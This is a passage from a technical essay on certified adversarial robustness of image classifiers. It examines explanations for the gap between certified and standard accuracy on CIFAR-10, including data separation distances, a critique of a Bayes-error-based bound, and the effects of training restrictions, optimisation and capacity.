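If closeness to the limit were the main cause, digits at radius 0.3 should have the largest gap. Their radius is eleven times as large a share of the limit as CIFAR-10's at 2/255, but their gap is only about a fifth as large. House numbers give a similar result. After removing three bad examples, Yang and colleagues found a distance of 0.094, which puts the limit at 0.047, and 8/255 is 67% of that. At this radius, Jovanović's team certified 28.9% of the house numbers with interval training and 29.0% of CIFAR-10, even though 8/255 is less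 than half as large a share of CIFAR-10's limit.

A radius of 0.30 is easy for the three-point dataset, since even the plain tent network, with sides of slope 1, has a provable radius of 0.5. Interval analysis would also certify all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for a network built from the approximation theorem's bumps. Boxes of radius 8/255 around images with different labels are at least 38 steps apart, which leaves room for the bumps to fall to zero. With 3,072 inputs, each bump takes 30,717 neurons, so a network of about 1.5 billion neurons could give each class its own sum of bumps.

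Even near the limit, one close pair of images is not enough for the theorem. In the three-point dataset, the middle point has neighbours with the other label at exactly the same distance on both sides. Suppose the point 2 moves to 2.5. The smallest distance is still 2, but the earlier network

1 - ReLU(-x) - 2 ReLU(x - 1)

is now completely provable. Its output is zero at -1 and 1.5, and interval analysis confirms the right label around all three points at every radius below 1. The measurements on CIFAR-10 don't show whether it contains an arrangement of images to which the theorem applies.

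These distances come from a sample, and a larger one could include closer pairs. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* reports a distance of 0.27 for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, which is larger than the distance Yang's team found in the full training set, as expected for a smaller sample. For 8/255 to reach the limit, two images with different labels would have to be within 0.063 of each other.

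The distance is also a poor guide to how hard the classes are to tell apart, because a single pixel can determine it. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) uses Euclidean distance for this reason, noting that the largest pixel difference between two images is nearly always close to 1. The measured distances show that the theorem does not rule out certifying these images, but they do not show how large a useful classifier would have to be or how hard it would be to train. The 1.5-billion-neuron network, for example, is perfectly robust on its training images but useless on new ones.

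### Overlapping classes

A different explanation attributes the limit to the data. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, start from the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier when the same input can have different labels. A robust classifier must assign each input's label to the whole box around it, so they spread each class's probability over such boxes. They prove that this spreading never reduces the Bayes error, and on one artificial dataset it raised the error from 5.39% to 9.66%.

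To apply this to CIFAR-10, they estimated each class's distribution by kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump of probability on every training image. They then calculated that no classifier could have a certified accuracy above 67.49% at 2/255. If this is right, no method can improve much on the current record of 65.08%.

However, the formula for the bound gives wrong answers in simple cases. Suppose there are two equally likely inputs, -1 with the label -1 and 1 with the label +1, and the radius is 0.9. The function f(x) = x correctly classifies every point within the radius of either input, and interval analysis proves it, so certified accuracy is 100%. Zhang and Sun's formula first spreads the inputs over [-1.9, -0.1] and [0.1, 1.9], then spreads the labels by another 0.9 and counts every point where they overlap as an error. The overlap runs from -0.8 to 0.8 and contains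 39% of the spread-out inputs, so the formula gives an upper bound of 61%. In effect, it requires robustness at inputs that have already moved by up to the full radius, so the figure of 67.49% is not a proven ceiling.

The estimated maximum of 67.49% also depends on the estimated distributions. In 3,072 dimensions, 50,000 images determine a distribution only loosely, and wider bumps make the classes overlap more. Attack results suggest that the true maximum is higher. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, a network trained without intervals classified 73.62% of the test images correctly under attack at 2/255. If 67.49% were the maximum, at least 6% of all test images would have to be vulnerable in ways that the attack missed.

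Measurements on real images show no overlap at these radii. Yang and colleagues prove that whenever classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is both perfectly accurate and robust with radius r. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) computes the smallest error that any classifier could have under attack on a given set of images. For CIFAR-10, it finds that this error is zero up to a radius of about 0.2, more than six times 8/255. Both results concern finite samples, which may not reveal overlap between the underlying distributions.

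Zhang and Sun reply that photography and compression lose information, so some images must be ambiguous. They point out that people who relabelled CIFAR-10 images disagreed about more than a third of them. But ambiguous images should also limit ordinary classifiers, which exceed 95% accuracy on the official labels, and Zhang and Sun themselves estimate the ordinary Bayes error at no more than 5.2%. Such ambiguity could account for a few points of the gap. Overlap between classes could explain the rest only if it appears when inputs can be perturbed and not before.

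### Restrictions, optimisation, capacity and data

The results at 2/255 support the view that full interval training restricts networks too much. Using smaller boxes or giving the interval loss less weight improved both standard and certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* varied the weight of the interval loss between 0.0005 and 0.05. Lowering the weight raised standard accuracy and accuracy under attack. It also raised certified accuracy, until the weight became so small that the verifier could no longer prove much.

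This explanation is the closest to that of Mirman and colleagues, because training restricts the network to tighten loose bounds. Their theorem proves that some looseness is unavoidable for any function of one input that rises and falls, but it doesn't establish how much accuracy a network must lose at a particular radius. At a radius of 8/255, the evidence for excessive restriction is weaker, since relaxing the interval loss raised certified accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

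Poor optimisation accounts for some of the earlier results. After Mao and colleagues retuned plain interval training, its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 3.1 points higher than previously published, though part of this gain may come from the different verifier. Tighter bounds also often train worse networks, which is further evidence of poor optimisation. But the searches by Kaulen and colleagues suggest that, at 8/255, better settings for the existing losses would improve results only slightly. Any large improvement there probably needs a different loss or architecture.

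The evidence on capacity is mixed. Making the standard network wider has brought only small gains, and doubling its width with plain interval training even lowered certified accuracy slightly at 8/255. The bump network shows that a very large network could be certified on the training set, but it doesn't show whether one of ordinary size could be.

Yang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to training methods that generalise poorly or let the output change too quickly near the data. The robust networks they tested did much better on training images than on test images, and dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, narrowed the difference. But they studied attack-based training, and poor generalisation explains less of the gap for interval methods. When Mao and colleagues strengthened the weight penalty, training and validation performance were roughly equal, yet both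 standard and certified accuracy remained far below the ordinary network's standard accuracy. Their networks therefore fail on many of the images they were trained on, even though there is a ReLU network that interval analysis can certify on all of those images.
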